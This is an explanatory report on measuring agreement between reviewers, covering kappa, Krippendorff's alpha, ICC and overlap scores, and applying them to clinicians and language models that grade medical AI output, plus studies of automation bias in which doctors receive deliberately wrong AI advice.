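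| Measurements or numerical scores | Intraclass correlation | Finds how much of the variation comes from real differences between cases |

**Weighted kappa** is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, with each disagreement weighted by its size. The result depends heavily on the weights. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reports two neurologists' diagnoses of 149 patients in Winnipeg, in four classes from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of patients, and 64 of their 85 disagreements were only one class apart. Calculated from that table, kappa is 0.21 unweighted, 0.38 if the weights grow in equal steps with distance, and 0.52 if they grow with the square of the distance. An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the data, and should consider whether the steps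 between classes are equally serious. For errors in a discharge letter, the step from "minor" to "serious" may matter far more than the step from "none" to "minor".

**Fleiss' kappa** is based on agreement between pairs of reviewers. Three reviewers make three pairs, so if two accept a draft and one calls it unsafe, one pair in three agrees. Observed agreement is the average of this share over all drafts. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all judgements. Kappa is then calculated from these two values with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Different reviewers can judge different drafts, provided every draft gets the same number of reviewers. Some drafts have two faults at once, such as a wrong drug and a missing test. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to such cases and advises checking the value for each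 category, because a low kappa in a rare category can have little effect on the overall value.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for labels, grades and numbers, and it uses every case with at least two ratings. With complete data on unordered labels, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half the ratings in three simulated data sets. Alpha changed by less than 1%, while Fleiss' kappa, which has to discard every incomplete case, was off by more than 20% in all three. They deleted ratings at random, but busy clinicians probably skip the long and difficult drafts, and no formula can recover the missing judgements.

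**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) suits measurements such as the diameter of a tumour. In its common form it is

variation between cases / (variation between cases + variation between reviewers + leftover error)

An ICC of 0.9 means that 90% of the variation in the measurements comes from real differences between tumours. If all the tumours are about the same size, the ICC falls even though the reviewers measure as well as before, much as kappa falls when errors are rare.

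The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) choose between them by asking whether the same people score every case, whether those people represent a larger pool of reviewers, whether one score or an average will be used, and whether absolute values matter or only the ranking. Absolute values matter when they guide treatment, because a radiologist who measures every tumour 3 mm too large still ranks them correctly but may cause patients to get the wrong treatment.

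Hospitals are most likely to misread agreement figures by overlooking whether they describe one reviewer or a panel's average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a non-medical paper on calibrating language models' judgements, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, while the ICC for the panel's average was 0.802. Averaging cancels part of each person's error. The paper's analyses use panel averages, but on a ward one doctor signs the letter, so the single-reviewer figure is the relevant one.

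### Confidence intervals with few unsafe cases

The kappa of 0.29 in the first table comes from 100 drafts, but agreement on unsafe drafts can be judged only from the ten that at least one doctor flagged. Both doctors flagged two of these, and only one doctor flagged each of the other eight. With so few flagged drafts, kappa could easily be very different if the hospital drew another 100.

A bootstrap estimates how much kappa could vary from one sample of drafts to another. A computer draws 100 drafts at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for that sample, repeats the process at least a thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of results. In about 13% of these samples, neither of the two drafts that both doctors flagged is included, and kappa is then zero or below.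 The interval runs from just below zero to about 0.65, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement.

Software also offers intervals from a formula that assumes a large sample. For Fleiss' kappa, Zapf and colleagues found that the share of these 95% intervals containing the true value was usually well below 95%, even with up to 1,000 cases. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, concludes that the usual formula is invalid for building confidence intervals. Bootstrap intervals did well in Zapf and colleagues' simulations, provided the computer drew whole cases with every reviewer's rating attached. Errors also tend to cluster within a letter, so an evaluator who has reviewers judge 30 sentences in each letter should draw whole letters. Çetin and Danış drew whole patients, keeping each patient's ten checklist items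 together.

A study can meet its planned sample size and still have too few rare cases to estimate kappa precisely. Çetin and Danış calculated that they needed 108 patients and enrolled 117. In the comparison where one physician called ten catheters inappropriate and the other called one, the 95% interval for kappa ran from 0.000 to 0.487.

A hospital can narrow the interval by collecting more drafts, and 1,000 in the same proportions would shrink the one in our example to roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The hospital can also plant errors until half the drafts are unsafe, which takes less work and gives a much tighter estimate of agreement on those errors. The resulting kappa applies only to that artificial mix, so the hospital should not quote it for ordinary work.

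### Where "substantial" agreement comes from

Many studies describe kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate", up to 0.80 as "substantial", and above that as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these labels to keep their terms consistent while discussing an example involving two neurologists. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", offered them as benchmarks for that example, and did not derive them from any study of how much disagreement harms patients.

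Other authors use different cutoffs or labels. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints a 1991 version by Douglas Altman in which "substantial" becomes "good" and "slight" becomes "poor", and says that what counts as good depends on how people will use the assessment. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that researchers usually hold the ICC to a stricter standard, often above 0.75. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 before basing a deployment decision on the ratings. The single-annotator alpha of 0.571 in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* would be "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and the paper says it is below the level Krippendorff considers reliable.

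An author who is free to choose the statistic can largely choose the label for the level of agreement. Agreement between the Winnipeg neurologists is "fair" without weights and "moderate" with squared weights. For our two doctors, it is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply these labels to AC1, because Landis and Koch made them for kappa and AC1 is nearly always higher. A reader who sees "substantial agreement" in a paper should look for the counts behind it. A hospital manager would learn more from "of the ten drafts that either doctor thought unsafe, they agreed on two" than from any of the labels.

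### Marked regions and free-text corrections

Kappa needs a list of cases that both reviewers judged. When reviewers outline tumours or strike out phrases, there is no such list, because nobody can count the places that neither of them marked. Overlap measures avoid this problem by ignoring the unmarked area.

Suppose two radiologists each outline 100 square millimetres of a scan, and 80 of these are common to both. The *Dice coefficient* is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, 160 / 200 = 0.80. *Intersection over union* is the shared area divided by the total area that either of them marked, 80 / 120 = 0.67. The two measures give different scores for the same outlines, so a score has to be reported with the name of the measure. The same displacement also lowers the score more for small regions than for large ones. If two identical square outlines are offset sideways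 by 2 mm, Dice is 0.80 when the squares are 10 mm wide and 0.95 when they are 40 mm wide. Neither measure shows whether the 2 mm difference lies in fat or across an artery.

For text, the usual equivalent is the F-score. The evaluator treats one annotator's marks as the standard and scores the other's against them. *RLIMS-P*, a paper on a tool that extracts protein data from abstracts, explains that the result is the same whichever annotator is the standard. The formula is the same as for Dice and for agreement on the unsafe class in the table of 100 drafts.

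Before applying any of these formulas, somebody has to decide when two marks refer to the same finding. One radiologist may circle a cluster of three nodules while her colleague circles each nodule separately. They may agree on nothing if the matching rule requires half the area to overlap, but they agree on everything if the marks only have to touch.

Agreement on free-text corrections is even harder to measure. The ward doctor and the pharmacist agreed that the model's apixaban line in the pneumonia letter was wrong, but disagreed about what was right. Suppose one reviewer marks five errors in a letter and another marks four. Three are in the same places, but the reviewers give the same correction for only one. Matching by place gives an F-score of 6 / 9, or 67%, which measures agreement on where the errors are. Matching by correction gives 2 / 9, or 22%, which measures agreement on how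 to fix them. Software that compares wording can't reliably match corrections, because "stop apixaban" and "do not stop apixaban" share most of their words. A clinician usually has to do the matching, under a rule written beforehand, and a second clinician should repeat some of it because matching is also a judgement.

The size of the unit being judged also affects measured agreement. In the catheter audit, the physician whose kappa on the overall verdict was 0.169 had a kappa of 0.630 with the senior rater across all 1,170 checklist decisions. Most items were easy, and the verdict depended on the few hard ones. Two doctors could likewise agree on nearly every sentence in a set of letters but disagree about which letters were safe to send.

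### Agreement and accuracy

Two doctors can agree and both be wrong, as when both accept the pneumonia letter without noticing that the chest X-ray is missing. If they accept all 100 drafts when six are unsafe, their agreement is 100% and their catch rate is zero. Kappa cannot be calculated here, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* makes the general point that reliability shows only whether classifiers choose the same answer, not whether that answer is correct.

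Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate they can be on average. If a draft is either safe or unsafe and two doctors disagree, one of them must be wrong. Eight disagreements over 100 drafts therefore mean at least eight wrong judgements out of 200, so the doctors' average accuracy is at most 96%. It could be much lower, because both doctors may be wrong on any of the 92 drafts they agree on.

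Comparing reviewers with a senior colleague does not establish who is correct. In the catheter audit, the three physicians working alone would have reported inappropriate use in 0.9%, 8.5% and 25.6% of the same patients. Çetin and Danış refuse to call the senior rater's figure of 8.5% correct, since seniority does not make a judgement true. Much of the gap came from one line on the form, which listed stroke as a cause of neurogenic bladder. One physician apparently accepted a stroke diagnosis as enough, while the other two wanted a documented bladder problem. The form allowed both interpretations, so more careful reading would not have resolved the disagreement.

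### Agreement after a shared hint

All these statistics assume that the reviewers judged separately. Suppose the two doctors in the first table see each other's marks before they submit, and in four of their eight disagreements one doctor switches to the other's mark, so that two drafts move to "both unsafe" and two to "both accept". Agreement rises from 92% to 96% and kappa from 0.29 to 0.65, which moves the customary label from "fair" to "substantial". The new kappa is the same whether the doctors corrected mistakes or one deferred to the other. For this reason, *Move Fast and Mend Things* and similar studies calculate agreement before the annotators meet to resolve their differences.

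A suggestion from the same AI system has this effect even if the reviewers never meet. Suppose an assistant flags 6% of drafts as unsafe. Without reading the drafts, two reviewers each independently follow it on a random 70% of them and guess on the rest, also calling 6% unsafe. Both follow the assistant on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of drafts, so their kappa is about 0.49, which counts as "moderate" agreement. It would be 0.49 even if the assistant's flags were random. Real reviewers do read the drafts, so some of their agreement comes from their own judgment, but a single kappa can't show how much comes from the suggestion. To find out, an evaluator has to have the reviewers judge some cases without it.

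Reviewers can still discuss the rules. Çetin and Danış cite earlier work in which agreement improved after auditors met to reconcile their criteria, and they recommend that raters practise on shared cases before an audit begins. If reviewers settle what "unsafe" means on practice drafts and then judge new ones alone, their agreement on the new drafts is a fair measure of how well they apply the definition.

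## How far clinicians agree when they judge AI output

In studies from 2026, clinicians who independently graded AI answers agreed almost completely on some questions and chose the same grade less than a third of the time on others. Some of this variation reflects real differences of opinion, but much of it comes from the grading scale, the statistic used to measure agreement, and how many of the answers were bad.

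### Ten qualities on a four-point scale

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form for grading health-related AI output. It covers ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, completeness, empathy and whether the output recognises uncertainty. Reviewers grade each one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team based the form on 69 publications and three rounds of comments from 23 experts. Fifteen doctors and pharmacists then tried it on 250 items, grading alone and without knowing which model had produced each item.

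| Material | Items | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to health questions on Reddit, 50 of them from users tagged as physicians | 150 | 4 medical practitioners |
| Health-related images and videos | 40 | 4 clinical pharmacists |
| Answers to continuing-education questions for pharmacists | 40 | 3 pharmacy academics |
| Letters from an oncologist to a family doctor | 20 | 4 oncologists |

Two reviewers gave the same grade between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time across these scenarios. Reviewers choosing evenly at random among the four grades would match 25% of the time. When the researchers merged the grades into "agree" and "disagree", reviewers matched between 59.3% and 79.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices.

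Cornelisse and colleagues also report values from 0.49 to 0.80 for Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when grades are close but not identical. Their weights count two grades one step apart as 89% agreement. That is reasonable when one oncologist agrees and another strongly agrees that a letter is safe, but "agree" and "disagree" are also one step apart, so two oncologists with opposite views of a letter's safety get the same 89%. The merged percentages are more informative for a hospital deciding whether to send the letter.

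All the reviewers were investigators on the study, and two had also sat on the expert panel that refined the form. Some had a short calibration meeting before they started. Clinicians using the form for the first time would probably agree less.

### Ordinary disagreement as a yardstick

Those figures are less alarming given that doctors often disagree about patients too. The two neurologists in Landis and Koch's example sorted the Winnipeg patients into four classes and agreed on 43% of them, near the middle of the OMNI range. Clinicians reading chest X-rays also agreed poorly on which findings outside the lungs were present, and the physicians in the catheter audit found very different rates of inappropriate use for the same patients.

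Some of this disagreement carries over to AI output. If a model writes "certain multiple sclerosis" and two neurologists put the patient in different classes, at least one of them has to object, however well written the output is. A better grading form cannot remove that part of the disagreement.

### Higher agreement, and what averages hide

Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists graded 180 chatbot answers about sexually transmitted infections. The ICC for a single reviewer ranged from 0.79 for accuracy to 0.95 for whether a reader could act on the answer, and the two specialists' scores never differed by more than one point. *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.855 for three raters judging the safety of 210 answers. *Safety, accuracy,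 empathy and information quality of six large language models* reports a kappa of 0.854 for five raters and 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease.

The five kidney raters agreed less on accuracy and empathy than on DISCERN and EQIP, two structured questionnaires for rating written health information. The single-rater ICC was 0.647 for accuracy and 0.552 for empathy, compared with 0.841 for DISCERN and 0.855 for EQIP. The same raters scored the same answers, so the difference must lie in what they were judging. A rater can point to a missing source in the text but has to decide for herself what counts as empathy. However, an ICC also rises when the answers differ more from one another, and the six chatbots may have varied more in their sourcing than in their tone.

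Some papers give only the ICC for the panel's average, which is always higher when reviewers agree at all. If *k* reviewers took part, the figure for one reviewer is

panel ICC / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × panel ICC)

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers graded 900 answers to questions from a German guideline on mouth cancer. The answers came from only 50 questions, each put to six models three times. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, three raters judged 140 consent texts for targeted therapies, half written by a model and half by physicians, without knowing who wrote each one. The table converts both studies' averages with the formula. The kidney paper reports both figures itself.

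| Judgement | Reviewers | ICC of the panel's average | ICC of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney answers, accuracy | 5 | 0.902 | 0.647 |
| Kidney answers, empathy | 5 | 0.860 | 0.552 |
| Mouth cancer answers, accuracy | 3 | 0.959 | 0.89 |
| Mouth cancer answers, clarity | 3 | 0.737 | 0.48 |
| Consent texts, item with the highest agreement | 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Consent texts, item with the lowest agreement | 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

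The last column applies to a single doctor signing a consent form. Even after averaging, four of the 13 consent items fell below 0.70, the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

High percent agreement can also mean that the reviewers had little to disagree about. The raters in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* scored 110 chatbot answers for patients who had vascular disease or were awaiting surgery. On each of two clinical scales, they gave the same score to 108 answers (98.2%). Weighted kappa was only 0.491, with an interval from −0.019 to 1.000, because nearly every answer had the same score. An anaesthesiologist who later graded 25 of the answers blind matched the agreed scores on 24, and the kappa for that comparison also had an interval from 0 to 1. The answers may well have been safe, but the study included too few risky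 ones to establish whether these raters would agree about a dangerous answer.

Most of these studies used general questions from the public, which specialists can answer from their own knowledge. To judge a discharge letter, a reviewer first has to find the relevant entries in the patient's chart. Agreement on chatbot answers may therefore not predict agreement on letters.

### Why reviewers disagree, and what helps

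A kappa lumps together disagreements with quite different causes, and some of them are much easier to fix than others.

Vague criteria are probably the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. Rewriting the instruction about temporary medication in Deschepper and colleagues' study, or the line about stroke in the catheter audit, would have taken almost no effort. thenote.app's *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* summarises research in metabolic health that replaced broad grades with narrow yes/no questions. Reviewers agreed significantly more than they did with ordinary rating scales, and took less than half the time. That account is second-hand, and part of any such gain may come from having fewer possible answers, since the OMNI percentages also rose when the researchers merged four grades into two without changing any judgements. A narrow question can also leave out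 something important, as when two doctors agree that a letter mentions follow-up but never consider whether it is the right follow-up.

Reviewers handle missing information in different ways. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* suggests how often this leads to disagreement, though it compares a computer system with official labels rather than one clinician with another. The system, VERDICT, decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Its developers examined all 59 of its disagreements with the labels in one test set. They attributed 31 to different ways of treating facts that the patient's record did not mention and 10 to the system misreading the text.

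A written rule for missing facts would make reviewers more consistent, but it wouldn't tell them what is true of the patient. VERDICT's developers call the choice of rule a value judgement. A strict rule that treats every unrecorded test as failed would exclude patients with incomplete records from trials, and such records are more common among people with poor access to care. Where the missing information exists, it is better to give it to the reviewer.

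Two clinicians can also agree on every fact but differ about how much harm to tolerate. In trial matching, wrongly excluding a patient may deprive him of his last treatment option, and nobody will notice. Wrongly including him wastes some staff time, and the trial site will usually catch the mistake. A reviewer who worries most about wrongful exclusion will accept matches that her colleague rejects. An annotation guide can set one threshold for everyone. A hospital's guide might, for example, count needless advice to call an ambulance as an error. Reviewers then apply the rule more uniformly, even if some disagree with it.

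Real clinical uncertainty is harder to reduce. In some of the disputes between Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators, a competent doctor could probably reject any given answer without being wrong. An adjudicator can still pick one, and a benchmark needs one, but picking it doesn't reduce the clinical uncertainty. It helps to let reviewers mark a case as open to more than one reasonable view.

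Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. A reviewer who skipped a line leaves the same grade as one who read it and thought it harmless. An evaluator can roughly estimate how much carelessness there is by giving reviewers the same outputs again some weeks later, because differences between a doctor's own two grades don't come from differences between specialties. Adjudication works well on these slips. The pharmacist who objected to "Apixaban: stopped" only had to point to the chart entry that recorded a pause.

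The evidence for training is mixed. It helped the auditors in the earlier work that Çetin and Danış cite, but many of Deschepper and colleagues' clinicians ignored the marking instructions even after being trained. The calibration meetings for OMNI did not produce close agreement on the four-point scale either. Neither of these last two projects had an untrained comparison group, so training may have helped even though much disagreement remained. Training seems most likely to work when the trainers already know which sentence in the guide people interpret differently.

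### The VERDICT audit

VERDICT's developers also tried to find out why a clinician disagreed with their reference standard. They needed an eligibility verdict for each of 552 patient-trial pairs, too many for clinicians to judge several times over, so they had GPT-5 judge each pair under five differently worded prompts and took the majority verdict. Agreement among the five answers showed that a verdict held when the prompt was reworded, but because one model gave all five, it was little evidence of whether five experts would agree.

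One clinician then judged 32 of the pairs without seeing the panel's verdicts, and disagreed with the panel on 15. The developers had chosen roughly eight pairs from each of four groups: pairs where VERDICT and its strongest rival both matched the panel, where only VERDICT did, where only the rival did, and where neither did. This concentrated the clinician's time on the doubtful cases.

For those 15, the clinician reconsidered with the panel's reasoning on the screen:

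| Result of the second look | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both interpretations defensible | 10 |
| Clinician adopted the panel's verdict | 4 |
| Clinician kept the original verdict | 1 |

The clinician's comments on the ten ambiguous pairs had a common theme. One was "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit". If a trial requires a diagnosis that is missing from the chart, then on a strict reading the chart doesn't establish that the patient qualifies. The panel was following a prescreening rule that lets staff confirm a missing fact at the first visit as long as nothing in the chart contradicts it. On this account, the two sides disagreed about what "eligible" meant, not about the patient, and one more sentence in the instructions might have prevented most of the dispute.

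That explanation is plausible, and the developers are open about the weaknesses of the evidence for it. The agreement rate depends on how one counts the ambiguous pairs:

| Treatment of the ten ambiguous pairs | Agreement on the 32 pairs |
|---|---|
| All count as agreement | 96.9% |
| Each counts as half | 81.3% |
| All count as disagreement | 65.6% |

The developers report the first two. They reject the third because the clinician had written that the panel's reading was defensible. But the clinician had also called the opposite reading defensible, so calling this full agreement is generous. The half-credit figure is called the headline statistic in the paper's text, but in a table the more lenient figure has that label.

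The second review was also one-sided. Besides the panel's verdict and its five judges' reasoning, the clinician saw up to three explanations from trial-matching systems, all chosen because they supported the panel. Nobody presented the case for the clinician's first verdict. A tired or polite reviewer might mark a pair "ambiguous" to avoid a dispute, and the result would look the same as a considered change of mind. As the developers point out, the one unchanged verdict shows that the clinician could still disagree, but it doesn't show how many of the other 14 changed because the argument was good.

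With one clinician, it is impossible to tell a common reading of the criteria from a personal habit. A second clinician might have agreed with the panel on the first pass, or kept their original judgements on the second. The developers acknowledge that they could not measure how often two clinicians would agree on these pairs, so there is no rate of agreement between clinicians to compare with the 96.9%. Any error that the clinician and panel shared on the other 17 pairs also stayed in the reference standard.

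The developers reweighted the results to estimate agreement over all 552 pairs. Kappa was 0.67 (interval 0.18 to 0.93) with half credit and 0.97 with full credit. Easy pairs, where both systems matched the panel, make up 82.1% of the whole set but only about eight of the audited pairs, so each of those eight carries roughly a tenth of the total weight.

A fairer test would have several clinicians look again, some with the panel's arguments, some with opposing arguments and some with nothing new. If most of them answered "ambiguous" whatever they were shown, the explanation about the criteria would be much stronger.

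### Language models as graders

Clinicians' time is scarce, so developers increasingly have a language model grade the outputs, as with the GPT-5 panel, and check its grades against a sample of physicians' grades.

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a grading model on a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. They used 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians from a pool of three classified each exchange without seeing each other's verdict, and they settled disagreements by discussion, with the third physician if necessary. The researchers gave the model the same scheme as a sequence of decisions, first whether the question was within the chatbot's scope, then whether the chatbot had handled it properly. They refined the model's instructions on 132 simulated questions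 and did not change them for the real ones.

Across the four categories of the scheme, the model matched the physicians' consensus in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Reduced to correct and incorrect, the results were:

| | Model says correct | Model says incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians say correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians say incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |
| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

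Physicians rated 72.2% of the chatbot's exchanges correct, and the model rated 71.1% correct. These averages are close partly because the model's errors largely cancel out: it marked 50 correct exchanges as incorrect and 35 incorrect ones as correct. Collaco and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of error, but their test would also find none if there were 300 of each. A developer tracking the chatbot from month to month may need only the average. If a hospital used the model to decide which answers physicians should read, they would read 372 instead of 1,285, but would miss 35 of the 357 incorrect ones, or about one in ten.

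The researchers reviewed the 50 false alarms and found that in half of them the model had flagged an answer as too vague or incomplete. In another ten, it had flagged generic emergency advice that the physicians had accepted. The model often applied a stricter threshold than the physicians did, and clinicians disagree with one another in the same way. The researchers did not review the 35 misses, where the risk to patients lies.

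The grader and the chatbot were also the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader had its own store of clinical guidance as well as the passages the chatbot had retrieved, but it could still share the chatbot's blind spots, as Collaco and colleagues acknowledge. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 and other models graded replies to patients' messages using the same rubric as clinicians. GPT-4 favoured replies from a bot built on GPT-4, which the paper attributes to a model's preference for its own style. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 favoured the same bot on all four criteria, so self-preference cannot fully explain the result. The models may favour prose written by any language model. If so, a hospital would not avoid the bias by choosing a grader from a different company.

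Comparing a model with the physicians' consensus or average also hides disagreements among the physicians. Suppose five doctors score the safety of one answer as 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another as 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Both average 4.2. A model that gives both answers 4.2 matches the average, but its score doesn't show that one doctor thought the first answer was dangerous. She may have been the only one who noticed a drug interaction. A grader meant to protect patients should report such a split, and its designers can test whether it does only if they keep the individual scores.

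Results in other studies vary with the task. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which the best model reached an ICC of 0.818 with human graders of clinical summaries. They also cite Williams and colleagues (2026), who tested models as graders of answers to community health workers' questions. The best model equalled human graders on only four of 11 criteria, and performance varied with the language.

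When VERDICT's developers gave other trial-matching systems explicit rules for missing information, the systems reached the decision those rules required in only 65% to 68% of cases, about as often as without the rules. Applying the rules separately to each criterion before the final decision raised the rate to between 71% and 81%.

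## How wrong AI advice changes a clinician's judgement

In most of the agreement studies, clinicians graded AI answers that they did not have to act on. A doctor on a ward has to make the decision, and she often reads the model's answer before she has reached her own. If the model is wrong, her judgement may be less accurate than if she had never seen its answer. Researchers usually measure this effect by giving clinicians advice with planted errors.

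### Following wrong advice and missing what the system did not flag

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of *commission* and errors of *omission*. The ward doctor would have made an error of commission if she had read about the bleeding in the chart and still left the model's apixaban line in the letter. Missing the chest X-ray may have been an error of omission, because nothing in the draft pointed to it.

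Some writers define commission and omission by the result instead. In AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), commission means reading a normal mammogram as cancer and omission means reading a cancer as normal. Under this definition, a radiologist who agrees when the software labels a cancer benign makes an error of omission, even though she has followed wrong advice. Classifying errors by what the software did is more useful for designing a review, because wrong advice gives the reviewer something on the screen to check, but without a prompt she has to search everything the software left unmarked.

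One proposed reason clinicians accept wrong AI advice is that checking takes effort and a plausible answer makes it seem unnecessary. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites Skitka and colleagues, who argued that people given automated cues are less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. Workload probably adds to this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

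Clinicians also defer more to outputs that are hard to verify, according to Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If so, clinicians should be less likely to challenge a risk score than a drafted medication list.

Correct advice builds trust, so some experiments begin with it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists received ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) opened with five correct examples for the same purpose.

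A clinician may also follow advice she does not believe. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the software's finding, even if they doubted it. The patient gets the same extra scan whether or not the radiologist believes the finding, but better training in reading scans would not change a decision made for legal reasons.

### When relying on the system is reasonable

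Suppose an AI system is right on 90 of 100 outputs. A reviewer who accepts everything ends with 90 right answers. A more sceptical reviewer corrects five of the ten errors but also overrules nine of the 90 correct outputs, so she ends with 86. She has fewer right answers despite a higher catch rate (50% against zero). She may still be the better reviewer if the errors she caught were dangerous and the outputs she wrongly overruled were trivial.

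Accepting a wrong output is not always a sign of automation bias. If a doctor cannot check a system that is usually right, following it is sensible, even though it will be wrong for some patients. It is automation bias if she gave too little weight to contrary evidence she had, or if she stopped looking because the software was there. To find out whether relying on a system helps overall, an evaluator has to compare the gain when the advice is right with the loss when it is wrong, taking into account how often errors occur in practice.

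AI advice can substantially improve the accuracy of physicians' answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest symptoms and asked them four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians saw advice from GPT-4 or could question it themselves, and could then change their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor. On the first question, only 12% had initially chosen the right answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

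No group in that study reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement. The advice also varied. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two to three days. 62% of the physicians had initially given this wrong answer, so the later version could have confirmed their mistake.

Liu and colleagues describe a simulation with 223 health professionals that measured the effects of correct and wrong AI advice against a baseline without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably meaning ten times the odds), while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline.

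### The trial with errors in half the cases

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically.

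The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups. Everyone had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. The control group received the recommendations unaltered. For the treatment group, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

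Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

| | Correct advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
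|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The preprint reports a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the 14-point difference. The size of the effect is still uncertain because the study included only 44 doctors, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

The control group received correct AI advice, so the trial does not compare doctors who had AI with doctors who had none. The treatment group's 73.3% could be worse than these doctors would have scored alone, or about the same. In an earlier American trial of similar design, physicians who used only conventional resources had a median score of 74%. The cases and the doctors were different, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the planted errors may have removed most of the benefit of good advice without leaving doctors worse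 off than with no AI.

Half of the treatment group's cases contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the treatment group scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. If only one case in 20 contained an error, the same effect would lower the average score by just 1.4 points. The actual drop could be larger, because doctors who rarely see an error may be less ready to notice one. For a patient whose case contains an error, the 28-point drop matters more than the average.

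All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course, and wrong AI advice still affected their judgement. Because the trial had no comparison group without the course, it cannot show whether the course helped.

### Mammograms, aneurysms and experience

Later work is usually compared with an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale that guides whether a woman needs a biopsy or further imaging. The researchers chose a category for each image themselves and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

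| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same in both columns, but even the very experienced group's scores differed widely between them. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to a biopsy for a healthy woman.

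As in the Pakistani trial, nobody worked without advice. The study had only five very experienced radiologists, who chose the correct category for about 71% of the 40 mammograms overall. With no unaided readings for comparison, it is unclear whether the suggestions helped or hurt them. Because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, the errors may not have resembled those of real software, which probably fails more often on images that radiologists also find hard.

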